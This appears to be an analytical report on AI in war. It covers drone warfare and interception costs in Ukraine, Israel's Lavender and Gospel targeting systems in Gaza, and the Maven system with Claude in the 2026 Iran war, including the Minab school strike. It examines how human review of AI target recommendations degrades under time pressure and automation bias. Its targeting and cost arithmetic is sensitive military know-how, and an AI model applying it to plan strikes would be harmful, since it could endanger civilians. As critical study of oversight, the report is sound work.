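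Drones probably cause most casualties in the war, but nobody has established the exact share. A Latvian intelligence service attributes 70 to 80% of deaths and injuries on both sides to them, according to *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties* (AzVision, 2026). Ukraine's military claims that its drones hit 33,019 Russian soldiers in December 2025, and its commander-in-chief said the figure was verified and linked to drone footage (Forces News, 2026). President Zelensky gave a figure of 35,000 for the same month, according to *Ukraine's Drone Strikes Hit Up to 100,000 Russian Troops in Late 2025* (Kabachynskyi, 2026). Counting from footage favours drones because, unlike mines, they film their own strikes, and units that earn points for hits have a reason to claim them.

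Journalists found that a leaked Russian registry attributed 177,009 of 194,885 combat deaths among people listed as military to explosions or shrapnel, according to UA.News' *The Ukrainian Armed Forces have advanced in two areas of Donetsk Oblast* (2026). Bullets were therefore not a major cause of death in these records, but the category combines drones with shells, bombs and mines, so it doesn't show how many deaths drones caused.

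The same drones can also help an attacker. In 2026 Ukraine began using them to hit Russian supply trucks and trains far behind the front, sometimes by more than 160 kilometres. ISW credits part of this success to the Hornet, a cheap American-made drone with a range of 150 kilometres. Russian military bloggers say its AI and satellite link let it keep working under jamming, though they may prefer to blame a remarkable weapon rather than their own army's mistakes.

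Ukraine combined these strikes with a ground attack near the town of Lyman in September. Its drones first cut supplies and attacked Russian drone pilots, and infantry and armoured vehicles then advanced. By mid-October Ukraine had retaken about 280 square kilometres, according to the Ukrainian corps commander quoted by Hindustan Times. He put Russian casualties at about 8,000, but Ukraine's losses are unknown. The operation suggests that drones favour whichever side controls the air just above the battlefield. When neither side controls it, the defender benefits because it can stay hidden while the attacker has to move.

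### Long-range attack and the price of interception

Far from the front, the fighting is mostly between Russia's long-range attack drones and Ukraine's air defence. The best-known type is the Shahed, an Iranian-designed, propeller-driven drone that flies to coordinates set before launch. Russia launched about 55,000 one-way attack drones in 2025, roughly five times as many as in 2024, according to Sandboxx's *In 2025 Russia launched five times more drones against Ukraine* (2026).

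The evidence is mixed on whether cheap drones overwhelm air defence by sheer numbers. Between April and December 2025, 11.5% to 18.7% of the drones launched each month hit something, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*. Excluding decoys, the share was 19.5% to 32.3%. Yet in some of the largest raids only 5% got through, compared with 40 to 50% in raids of 100 to 200 drones. If numbers alone overwhelmed the defence, a larger share should have got through in the larger raids. Distance may explain part of the difference, because drones sent deep into Ukraine have to pass more defences.

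Ukraine shot down 4,859 of the 6,473 Shahed-type drones that Russia launched in October 2026, or 75%, according to its General Staff. UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026) reports that Ukraine stopped 89% of ordinary Shaheds but only 66% of the faster, jet-powered versions. Those percentages imply that about 60% of the drones were jet-powered. From 22 to 28 November, Ukraine shot down 77.4% of the jet-powered drones, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. One week is too short to prove a trend, and all these figures are Ukraine's reports of its own performance.

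Press estimates in 2025 usually put the cost of a Shahed at $20,000 to $50,000 and that of a Ukrainian interceptor drone at a few thousand dollars. By the cost ratio used earlier, even if Ukraine needed eleven $3,000 interceptors to destroy one $35,000 Shahed, it would still spend less than Russia. A Patriot missile costs about $4 million, so using one against a Shahed would cost Ukraine more than Russia even if it never missed. Cheap interceptors also let Ukraine save Patriots for ballistic missiles, which drones cannot catch.

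The cost calculation is less favourable to the defender near the front. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian drone specialist who has advised the defence minister, puts the price of a basic Molniya drone at about $1,500, while a Lancet may cost up to $68,000. If interceptors cost $3,000 each and half of them hit, each kill costs $6,000. That is far less than the price of the most expensive Lancet, but four times that of a basic Molniya. Firing at a Molniya may still be worthwhile if it would otherwise destroy an armoured vehicle. These figures exclude the cost of the radars and crews that find the targets. Ukraine's General Staff claims to have brought down 7,225 of 7,947 Lancet and Molniya drones, or 91%, in the week to 4 November 2026, according to Libertad Digital's *Ucrania dispara su eficiencia en defensa aérea* (2026). It did not say which weapons brought the drones down or how many shots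 they needed, so the 91% cannot be used as the hit rate in this calculation.

Ukraine has the attacker's advantage in its own long-range campaign because Russia has too many scattered targets to defend. *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Ukraine was launching more than 300 long-range drones a day and that Zelensky wanted 1,000. Ukrainian officers interviewed by RUSI, a British defence institute, estimated that about 10% of drones reach well-defended targets (Militarnyi, *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*). Planners therefore prefer sites without air defence, or places such as fuel depots, where a few hits can start a large fire.

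### How each side answered the other

Rapid fielding gives an advantage only until the enemy copies or counters the new system. The table gives four examples. The last column describes what happened next, though not necessarily because of the countermeasure.

| Move | Countermove | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's drones make large assaults too costly | Russia sends small groups to infiltrate on foot | Russia takes about a third more land in 2025 than in 2024 |
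| Rubikon, an elite Russian drone unit, attacks Ukrainian supply routes from early 2025 | Ukraine hunts Rubikon's operators from August 2025 and later attacks Russian supply routes | Russia's advance slows sharply in 2026 |
| Russia fits many drones with terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, in January 2026 | SpaceX blocks Russian users on 1 February | Russian crews switch to antennas that are easier to find and attack |
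| Ukraine's defences bring down most ordinary Shaheds | Russia switches increasingly to jet-powered drones | More jets than ordinary Shaheds get through |

In the first example, Russia advanced faster in 2025 even though both sides were flying more drones than before, which suggests that drones don't simply favour defence. Euromaidan Press attributes part of the faster advance to infiltration. In the fourth example, a Ukrainian aviation expert quoted in UNN's *Ukraine intercepts up to 99% of Russian attack drones* (2026) reports that Russia planned to build at least 3,000 jet-powered drones a month by the end of 2026. But Russia launched 1,126 in the last full week of November, a rate of about 4,800 a month, so the plan may be out of date or Russia may be using up its stocks.

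The Starlink case shows the power of suppliers. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) describes how satellite links let Russian FPV drones reach Ukrainian supply lines at longer ranges. SpaceX ended this by changing who could use its network, without new weapons or a new law. Ukraine relies on SpaceX too. In late November, outages in Starshield, SpaceX's military service, raised Ukraine's drone losses, forced it to cancel some strikes and made interception harder, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ані російські, ані українські сили не просунулися на фронті 28 листопада* (2026).

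### Fewer tests before use

Ukraine fielded AI guidance widely before it compared the products under common conditions. In September 2026, the defence ministry and Brave1 announced their first large trial of automatic guidance against moving ground targets. More than 70 models of weapon systems with AI or computer vision were already in use by then. Each drone in the trial had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it without the pilot's help. Seven companies took part and had up to three attempts each. Six hit the target at least twice, and the organisers recommended their products for purchase.

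Three attempts are too few to distinguish good guidance from mediocre. With a pass mark of at least two hits in three attempts, a drone that hits half the time would pass 50% of trials, and one that hits 90% of the time would pass 97%. The published conditions mention neither jamming nor friendly or civilian vehicles that the software might confuse with the target. Brave1, which helped run the trial, aims to spread this technology as widely as possible, so it has an interest in products passing.

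In practice, most testing happens in combat. This is a reasonable way to measure whether a cheap attack drone works, since the next order can go to a better product, but a poor way to discover mistakes about targets. The points system and the drone ranking reward confirmed hits on the enemy, and neither is designed to count strikes on friendly troops or civilians. There is no reliable public count of friendly strikes by AI-guided drones. The expert quoted by UNN predicts that an error during a long autonomous flight could endanger Ukraine's own forces or civilians, but does not report an actual accident.

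Legal checks are equally hard to assess. Ukraine and Russia are both parties to Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 obliges them to review new weapons. Little is publicly known about whether either country reviews each guidance module or repeats the review after an update. There are outside checks on Ukrainian purchasing, but they concern corruption. Ukraine's anti-corruption agency, the NACP, argues in *Ministry of Defense implements new approach to UAV procurement* that buying according to proven performance protects the budget from lobbying. Buying this way may also keep bad drones away from the front, but it does not audit how the software chooses what to follow.

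Kreps argues that several armies have adopted AI faster than they have developed doctrine, training and oversight for it, and recommends that every AI recommendation be logged with the software version, the time and the supporting evidence. These records would help investigators after an accident but would not stop deliberate abuse. ISW describes Russian FPV pilots in southern Ukraine attacking civilians they can see clearly on their screens, and a United Nations inquiry concluded that these attacks amount to war crimes and crimes against humanity. Keeping a human in the loop protects civilians only if the pilot obeys the law and someone punishes those who don't.

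### Are drones really the cause?

The front became static before drones reached their present numbers. When Ukraine's summer 2023 offensive stalled, largely in deep minefields covered by Russian artillery and helicopters, both sides had far fewer FPV drones. That winter, delays in American aid left Ukraine short of shells. The shortage made attacks harder and encouraged units to use drones instead of artillery, so it may explain part of the rise in casualties from drones. Drones can make older obstacles more effective, for instance by attacking vehicles that stop in front of a minefield.

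Manpower also matters. Ukraine holds parts of the front so thinly that small Russian groups can slip through. A Ukrainian officer told reporters for the Hindustan Times article that Russians outnumber Ukrainians by about six to one near the town of Dobropillia. Russia's reported casualties have exceeded its recruitment since December 2025, which could slow its advance regardless of which weapons caused them.

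Specialists disagree about how much drones have changed war. *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), from the Washington research institute CNAS, concludes that they have transformed the battlefield gradually. It notes that most drones were small, flown by humans and not widely networked, and that neither side gained a decisive edge because both kept adapting. Its description of the drones is now dated, because AI guidance, Delta and drones with much longer ranges have since spread, but its point about adaptation still fits the evidence. Mandle (2026), writing for the US Army War College, also sees evolution so far, but thinks that full autonomy might bring a revolution.

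On the other side of the dispute, Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, argues that cheap drones have transformed war by undermining the old principle of concentrating forces. The kill zone supports this argument, because an attacker who gathers troops for a breakthrough now gives hundreds of cheap weapons a target. Fried (2025), in *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*, accepts that drones have revolutionised tactics but doubts that the effect will last as defences improve. Rising interception rates partly support her doubts, though Russia's jets show that the attacker can also improve.

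Salinas and LeVay (2026), in *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?*, ask whether the armies' difficulty in moving and coordinating their forces explains more than drones do. This resembles Biddle's argument that skill can matter more than equipment. The Lyman operation partly supports this argument, because the corps that carried it out was one of Ukraine's best and had ample resources. But its commanders still had to suppress Russian drones before armour could move, so skill did not make the drones irrelevant.

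Explanations of Ukraine's gains in early 2026 differ. CFR's *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* (2026) attributes the recapture of about 200 square kilometres in five days of February largely to expanded drone operations. ISW finds "no single reason" for the gains and also credits better planning, a new corps structure and attacks on Russian air defences. It regards Russia's loss of Starlink as a catalyst rather than the original cause, because Ukraine's attack had begun by 29 January, before the cut-off. ISW's account seems more convincing because several of these changes happened at once, although ISW openly urges Ukraine's partners to send more help.

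The effect of AI is harder still to isolate. Hits with AI guidance multiplied in the months when Russia's advance almost stopped, but strikes by drones that may use no AI multiplied too. Ukraine could estimate the effect better by comparing similar units that received guidance modules at different times but faced similar jamming and had similar supplies of shells. Its digital systems already record many of the orders and hits needed for this comparison, but the ministry would also have to count misses.

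## Israel's targeting systems in Gaza: human review at speed

In Gaza, Israeli software proposes people and buildings as targets, and officers decide whether to accept them. In Ukraine, by contrast, a pilot usually picks the target and the drone's software then follows it. The Israeli officers can reject a target before anyone fires, which is the most direct form of oversight. Most of the evidence on how they used this power comes from the Israeli military and from unnamed officers who served in it, and the two accounts conflict.

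The war began after Hamas, the Palestinian armed group that ruled Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023. By mid-December Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

### From data to a strike

Lavender identifies people as potential targets, and the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) identifies buildings and other objects. The fullest description of Lavender is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call based on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers.

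According to these officers, the process started with surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Engineers gave Lavender the records of known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The program learned which traits those people shared, looked for those traits in everyone else, and rated almost every resident from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Officers set a threshold, and anyone above it became a potential target. After an officer checked the name, other software, including a tool called "Where's Daddy?", tracked the person and sent an alert when he entered his family home. Officers then considered how many civilians a strike might kill, and the air force bombed the house.

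The exact inputs are secret. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar "target machine" and lists signs that could raise a person's rating, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones or addresses. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that displaced people also change phones and move repeatedly. Signs that identified militants in peacetime may therefore flag displaced people during a bombing campaign.

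Human Rights Watch (2024) thinks Lavender probably uses "positive unlabeled learning", in which a program learns from confirmed members and a much larger group of people whose status is unknown. Because the data includes no confirmed civilians, the program cannot learn directly what an innocent person with suspicious habits looks like.

Less is known about the Gospel, which combines data from many sources and suggests objects that may have a military use. Press reports cited by Human Rights Watch say that its targets included tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and civilian structures that the military attacked to put public pressure on Hamas. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* casts doubt on whether the system is as sophisticated or autonomous as some reports claim.

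### The military's account and the officers' account

The Israel Defense Forces, or IDF (2024), confirm that both tools exist and that they first used the Gospel in operations in 2021. Under their procedures, an analyst must examine each of the Gospel's suggestions independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The IDF updated this account in October 2026 and still say it is "completely false" that the tools select targets autonomously.

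| Subject | Officers who spoke to +972 Magazine | IDF |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | A program that rates how likely each person is to be a militant | A database that cross-references existing intelligence |
| Number of people | As many as 37,000 marked at the peak | Not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack |
| Human check | About 20 seconds, mainly to confirm that the target was a man | An independent examination by an analyst |
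| Errors | About 10% in an internal check | No figure; the tools reduce the risk of error |
| Civilian deaths | For a time, a fixed limit of 15 or 20 for each junior militant | A separate assessment for every strike |

Much of the disagreement arises because one side cites written procedure and the other cites reported practice, so both could be accurate. An analyst may be required to examine every name but spend only 20 seconds on each. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the Israeli military does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale.

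It is hard to accept the IDF's statement to The Guardian that it does not use an AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". In February 2023 the head of AI at Unit 8200 gave a private lecture at Tel Aviv University about a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". He said that his unit ranks the results and sets a threshold, and that people make the final decision. He was promoting the technology, so he had no obvious reason to invent a system that critics would dislike. Human Rights Watch believes that the tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology.

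The officers' accounts also have weaknesses, because they come from anonymous sources and are not fully consistent. Some officers said the army authorised sweeping use of Lavender about two weeks into the war, after checking a sample of its results. Another said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two, which would mean it was ending as the authorisation arrived. A third remembered the permissive policy lasting for most of his service. It is also not known how many of the 37,000 people the air force attacked.

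### What a 10% error rate means

Intelligence staff manually checked several hundred people whom Lavender had marked as affiliated with Hamas and judged that it was right about 90% of them. A 10% error rate among 37,000 people would mean 3,700 mistakes.

If the sample contained 300 people, sampling error alone means the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 7% and 13%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. The share who were not fighters could be much higher, because the sample reportedly measured affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's police and civil defence. A person could therefore count as a correct result without being a fighter. Someone who worked with Lavender's developers said the developers had included civil defence workers in the training data as "Hamas operatives".

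A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said that officers also lowered the threshold for marking someone as a militant when they ran short of targets, and that the system then began to mark police and civil defence workers. In an invented example, a strict threshold marks 20,000 people, of whom 90% are militants. Lowering it adds 17,000 people, of whom only 60% are militants, because the clearest cases are already on the list. The error rate for the whole list is now about 24%, but the only check, made before the change, found an error rate of 10%.

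For this reason, whoever sets the threshold has more power over the number of wrongly marked civilians than the officer who approves each name. Legal scholar Taylor Kate Woodcock and computer scientist Rainer Rehak make a related argument about Lavender in an interview whose title sums up their view, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*. Yet one of +972 Magazine's sources described adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. He later thought that someone more senior should have made such a serious decision.

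### Six minutes or 36 seconds

Software can produce recommendations much faster than an army can train people to check them. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that in the May 2021 operation a targeting system produced 100 in a day. He said that forces attacked half of them.

If a targeting cell receives 100 recommendations a day and has ten hours of reviewers' time, each recommendation gets six minutes, which might be enough to read a summary of the evidence and notice that a phone was passed to someone else last week. At 1,000 recommendations a day, each gets 36 seconds, which is barely enough time to open the file.

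Mistakes can therefore grow faster than the number of targets. Suppose that 10% of recommendations are wrong, and that reviewers catch 60% of the errors when they spend six minutes on each recommendation but only 10% when they spend 36 seconds. With 100 recommendations at six minutes each, the cell would approve four wrong ones. With 1,000 at 36 seconds each, it would approve 90, which is more than 22 times as many mistakes from ten times as many recommendations.

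The next table applies the same arithmetic to 37,000 names, with a hypothetical team of 20 reviewers who each work ten hours a day.

| Time for each name | Reviewer-hours | Working days for the team |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | About 1 |
| 6 minutes | 3,700 | About 19 |
| 2 hours | 74,000 | 370 |

An army with more recommendations than it can review can add reviewers, let a queue build up, or raise the threshold so that the software marks fewer people. B. recalled superiors shouting for more targets, and the officers say the threshold was lowered to supply them. On this account, commanders relaxed the review because they wanted more strikes than careful review would have allowed, and the volume of recommendations was not the only cause.

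The remaining check could not catch the most common mistakes. Officers listened to tell whether the voice was male or female, because Hamas's military wing has no women. According to B., most errors occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man, and a man's voice would pass the check. He felt he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

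### Experiments on trust in machines

Automation bias could weaken review even where officers have enough time. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for it in a 2024 study of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft, with or without advice from a person or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. People who knew a little relied on it too much, and this effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and the way the experimenters described the adviser's competence also affected the results.

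Two experiments by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, also published in 2024, resembled a targeting decision more closely. More than 500 participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then classified one from memory and decided whether to fire. A robot or an on-screen AI then gave random advice. When the advice contradicted their choice, participants reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

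Professional experience doesn't necessarily stop people from relying too much on automation. In a 1998 study by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, airline pilots in a simulator received a false automated warning of an engine fire and shut the engine down, even though other instruments showed it was running normally. Pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments.

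None of these settings closely resembles a wartime targeting cell. Holbrook's volunteers were untrained, had no quota to meet and had not lost friends in the fighting, and nobody would die if they were wrong. Intelligence officers know their subject better, which should help them to spot errors. But they may also be more vulnerable, because they seldom learn that a target was innocent, whereas an experimenter always knows the right answer. Holbrook's participants also formed their own opinion before they received the machine's answer, while Lavender's reviewers started with a name that the system had already marked.

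Automation bias is an unintended lapse, but much of what the officers describe was policy. They said the army told them to treat Lavender's result almost as an order and did not require them to look at the underlying intelligence. Training could make reviewers more sceptical, but it would achieve little if their orders gave them no time or reason to act on their doubts. B. trusted the "statistical mechanism" more than a grieving soldier. That was a deliberate judgement, and it might be correct for some decisions, though the system had been trained on people's choices about who counted as a militant.

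### Later testimony and investigations

More insiders have spoken since 2024. TRT World's *How Israeli military’s AI is marking Gaza children, civilians for death*, from Turkey's state broadcaster, summarises a Washington Post investigation in which soldiers described a tool for estimating how many people remained in an area. Before bombing 50 buildings in northern Gaza, officers compared the number of active phones with an estimate of the population. If less than 25% of the residents seemed to be there, the strike could go ahead. The soldiers said the tool did not count children without phones or people whose phones were switched off. For example, if 400 of a block's 1,000 residents had stayed but only 200 had working phones, the tool would report 20% and the strike could go ahead.

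In the source code of a public Israeli military website, Human Rights Watch found data that may come from a related system. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks, with population figures that matched a ten-year-old census. It is among the few pieces of evidence that do not depend on testimony, though Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the military used it.

In September 2026 the documentary *NAZA*, named after an Israeli military acronym for civilian casualties, presented 24 soldiers and intelligence officers with their faces and voices disguised. The film builds on reporting published between 2023 and 2025 (Bahr 2026, *Oscar-winning Israeli filmmakers' documentary on Gaza war premieres at Venice Film Festival*). Its witnesses may include some of the earlier six, so they cannot be counted as 24 new sources. One of its directors, Yuval Abraham, also wrote the original Lavender investigation,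 so he has been involved in producing much of the public evidence. The military replied that the witnesses' identities "cannot be verified" and that only people select and approve strikes (The Times of Israel, *IDF rejects testimonies in Israeli-made documentary about AI-powered killing in Gaza*).

Linking a particular death to the software is even harder. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) investigated strikes it attributes to Lavender. One of them killed the family of a man named Obeid, who blames the strike on AI-generated information. Only the military's records could show what the system recommended and what the reviewer saw. Kreps observes that without such records, commanders cannot diagnose their own mistakes either.

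By August 2026 the Israeli military had looked into about 150 cases out of tens of thousands of attacks, and no senior officer had faced trial, according to TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, a Turkish state media report on a later +972 investigation. TRT Haber is openly hostile to Israel, so the figures need independent confirmation. The report also includes an allegation that whenever the military killed someone the algorithm had marked, it recorded that person as a terrorist. If so, the system's mistakes would appear in the records as successes.

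In September 2025 Microsoft stopped providing some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The withdrawal may have affected the data available for intelligence work, but it did not change how long an officer must spend reviewing a target.

### More precise, or just more?

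The IDF argues that its tools make targeting more precise, because analysts see more of the relevant intelligence and make fewer errors. This is plausible. An analyst who searches five databases by hand may miss a report that a weapons store has become a shelter, and software that brings the reports together could prevent a strike on the shelter.

The IDF's claim and the critics' claim could both be true, because better precision for each target can still lead to more harm overall. Suppose the old method produced 50 targets a year with a 5% error rate, or two or three mistakes. A system that produces 100 targets a day with a 2% error rate would make 730 mistakes a year.

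Strikes on correctly identified targets can also kill many bystanders. Three officers told +972 Magazine that the air force used only unguided bombs against junior militants, to save expensive munitions, and that these bombs destroyed whole houses. The IDF says that most of its munitions are precision-guided and that aircraft computers make unguided bombs accurate, but an accurate bomb can still kill the family inside the targeted house.

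The IDF said it had hit 15,000 targets by the 35th day of the war. According to TRT Haber, that was twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014, which makes the daily rate about three times as high. In a November 2023 investigation of the Gospel, Abraham names the software as one cause of the increase, along with wider permission to bomb non-military targets and looser limits on civilian deaths. All three changes came at about the same time, and the military has not published anything that would separate their effects.

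### The attacker's gain and its limits

In earlier operations in Gaza, the Israeli air force sometimes ran out of targets before it ran out of bombs. Software that quickly finds targets removes that limit, so the attacker can keep up much heavier fire. This effect on the balance is inferred from the rates of target production and attack, since nobody has measured how many strikes would have taken place without the software.

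If reviewers really check each target, their time limits how many can be approved. A cell that insists on six minutes per target and has ten reviewer-hours can approve at most 100 a day, however many the software proposes. But raising that limit need not take many people. The IDF's announced total works out at about 430 targets a day. Giving each one two hours of review would take 860 reviewer-hours, or 86 people working ten-hour days, and 172 people if reviewers rejected half the proposals. Trained analysts who read Arabic are scarce, but either number is small for an air force that can strike 430 targets in a day. The army could also change its rules quickly. According to B., it cut the permitted number of civilian deaths for each junior militant from 15 to five after the first week, found that this made attacks difficult, and raised it again.

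Proposals for making human review effective differ in how much they rely on the software. Kreps suggests that forces could act immediately on identifications with high confidence, send those with medium confidence to a human reviewer, and gather more intelligence on the rest. This leaves more time for doubtful cases, but it would have helped little with Lavender if a high rating meant only that someone behaved like a Hamas employee. *Governing Acceleration*, a student essay in Oxford Political Review, recommends deliberate delays for high-risk decisions and independent teams that challenge the software's recommendations. A commander could also add known errors to the queue and count how many the reviewers catch, as airport security services do with fake images of weapons. A reviewer who approves all of the errors needs more time or better evidence, or should be reassigned.

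Checking targets carefully is militarily useful as well as legally required. An enemy that knows software is choosing the targets can fill the list with decoys. If half of 1,000 proposed missile launchers are plywood, a targeting cell that spends 36 seconds on each will waste hundreds of bombs, while one that checks carefully will use fewer bombs and destroy more real launchers. Hamas had few means of exploiting such mistakes and no air force to strike back with. A state with its own aircraft and missiles could exploit them and strike back, and could use similar software to find the attacker's launchers, so the advantage Israel gained in Gaza would probably be smaller in a war between equals.

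## The 2026 Iran war and the Minab school strike

Iran, unlike Hamas, could respond to an air campaign with missiles and long-range drones. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American planners used software that puts intelligence, target lists and strike planning on one screen. That morning American missiles destroyed an elementary school in the southern town of Minab, killing about 120 children. The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March but had not published its findings by late November, so most of what outsiders know about the failure comes from leaks.

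### The Maven Smart System

Palantir, an American data company, builds the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the Pentagon's Maven programme. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, it replaces work that staff did in eight or nine separate systems, copying information between them by hand.

The system starts by gathering data. In 2024 Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East, connected it to 179 sources. Computer-vision models, programs that recognise objects in images, draw a yellow box around each possible target, and analysts confirm or correct the labels. Once a user selects a target, another algorithm ranks the aircraft and weapons that could hit it, taking account of time, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch the result in the same program.

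Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language, are a later addition to Maven. During the Iran war Maven used Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic, even though the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic over its contract. A former Maven official told the journalist Katrina Manson that such models can search thousands of detections for patterns over time, help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. According to The Decoder's summary of Guardian reporting, Palantir's system also recommends weapons and evaluates the legal grounds for a strike. These accounts do not show what planners asked Claude about any particular target in Iran.

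The best public evidence of Maven's speed comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024. A targeting cell of about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison, which CSIS quotes, covers output but not error rates.

### Where the figure of 1,000 targets comes from

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, according to US military fact sheets and statements that Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026) summarised on 1 March. Some accounts credit AI with finding about 1,000 targets in that period, but the number comes from the military's count of targets struck. On 2 March, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, attributed the campaign to "months and in some cases years of deliberate planning" against that set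 of targets, according to IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*.

The Washington Post then connected the number to AI. Its story, reprinted by The News as *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), describes Maven and Claude as tools that the military used to strike 1,000 targets. The Post credited the system with suggesting "hundreds" of targets, but a summary at the top of The Decoder's article says Claude helped generate around 1,000, which confuses the number of targets struck with the number that AI helped propose.

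Senior officials said that Maven helped them identify the most important targets and select weapons, according to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The number of the 1,000 targets that Maven proposed is not public. CSIS calls the first day's total ten times what was possible before Maven, but Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, put the effort at nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). These comparisons are hard to reconcile. If American forces managed about half as much in 2003 without Maven, the factor of ten may describe how fast staff can prepare targets, not how many the armed forces can hit.

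The pace also fell after the first day. US forces had struck about 6,000 targets after 13 days, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet*, and more than 13,000 by 6 April, according to CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). They therefore struck roughly 420 targets a day from day 2 to day 13 and 280 a day over the next 25 days. A target list prepared long in advance would explain this pattern, but so would a shortage of munitions or of targets worth hitting.

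### The strike

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood beside a naval compound of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the building and its grounds, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times that draws on officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. Just Security, a legal journal, reports three missiles in rapid succession, while Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* mentions two strikes about 40 minutes apart. A 40-minute gap might have given somebody time to notice the mistake and call off the second strike.

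Estimates of the dead range from about 150 to 180, but they agree closely on the number of children.

| Source of the estimate | Total dead | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Drop Site News, from interviews with witnesses | At least 156 | 120 |
| Bloomberg | More than 150 | At least 123 |
| Iranian state television | 168 | 123 |
| US senators' letter of July 2026, citing reports | At least 175 | About 120 |

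WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) gives the Drop Site count, which also includes 26 teachers. The Iranian figure comes from *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, and the senators' figure comes from a letter by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). In March, an Iranian-American journalist told Fox News that only sources tied to the Iranian government had confirmed any numbers. Drop Site's later interviews with teachers, parents and rescuers make a much lower total unlikely.

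Every detailed account of the cause begins with old information. The land belonged to the naval base until 2015, according to The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school*. Satellite images show that by 2017 walls and new entrances separated the school from the base, and by 2018 it had a football pitch and brightly painted walls. The Los Angeles Times reports that an American analyst noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them, but in a system not connected to the main database from which planners draw targets. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, later gave Centcom the outdated data. The school appeared on online maps and had a public website.

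A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that the United States had acted on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. This intelligence and the outdated database could both explain the strike if planners thought the commander was inside what the database still listed as a military building. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, because the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and went ahead recklessly. "Reasonable grounds" is a less demanding standard than a criminal court would apply.

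### The part AI played

The school was listed in Maven under its old military label, alongside other possible targets, and became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know why staff expected this. Much of the work of preparing target lists took several minutes, compared with hours in earlier wars.

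This is evidence that automation bias was one of several causes, but not that AI chose the school. The officials did not claim that a vision model had mistaken the building for a barracks, and no public account establishes whether Claude processed any information about it. Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. A Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) in March also attributed the mistake to a probable intelligence error on the target list.

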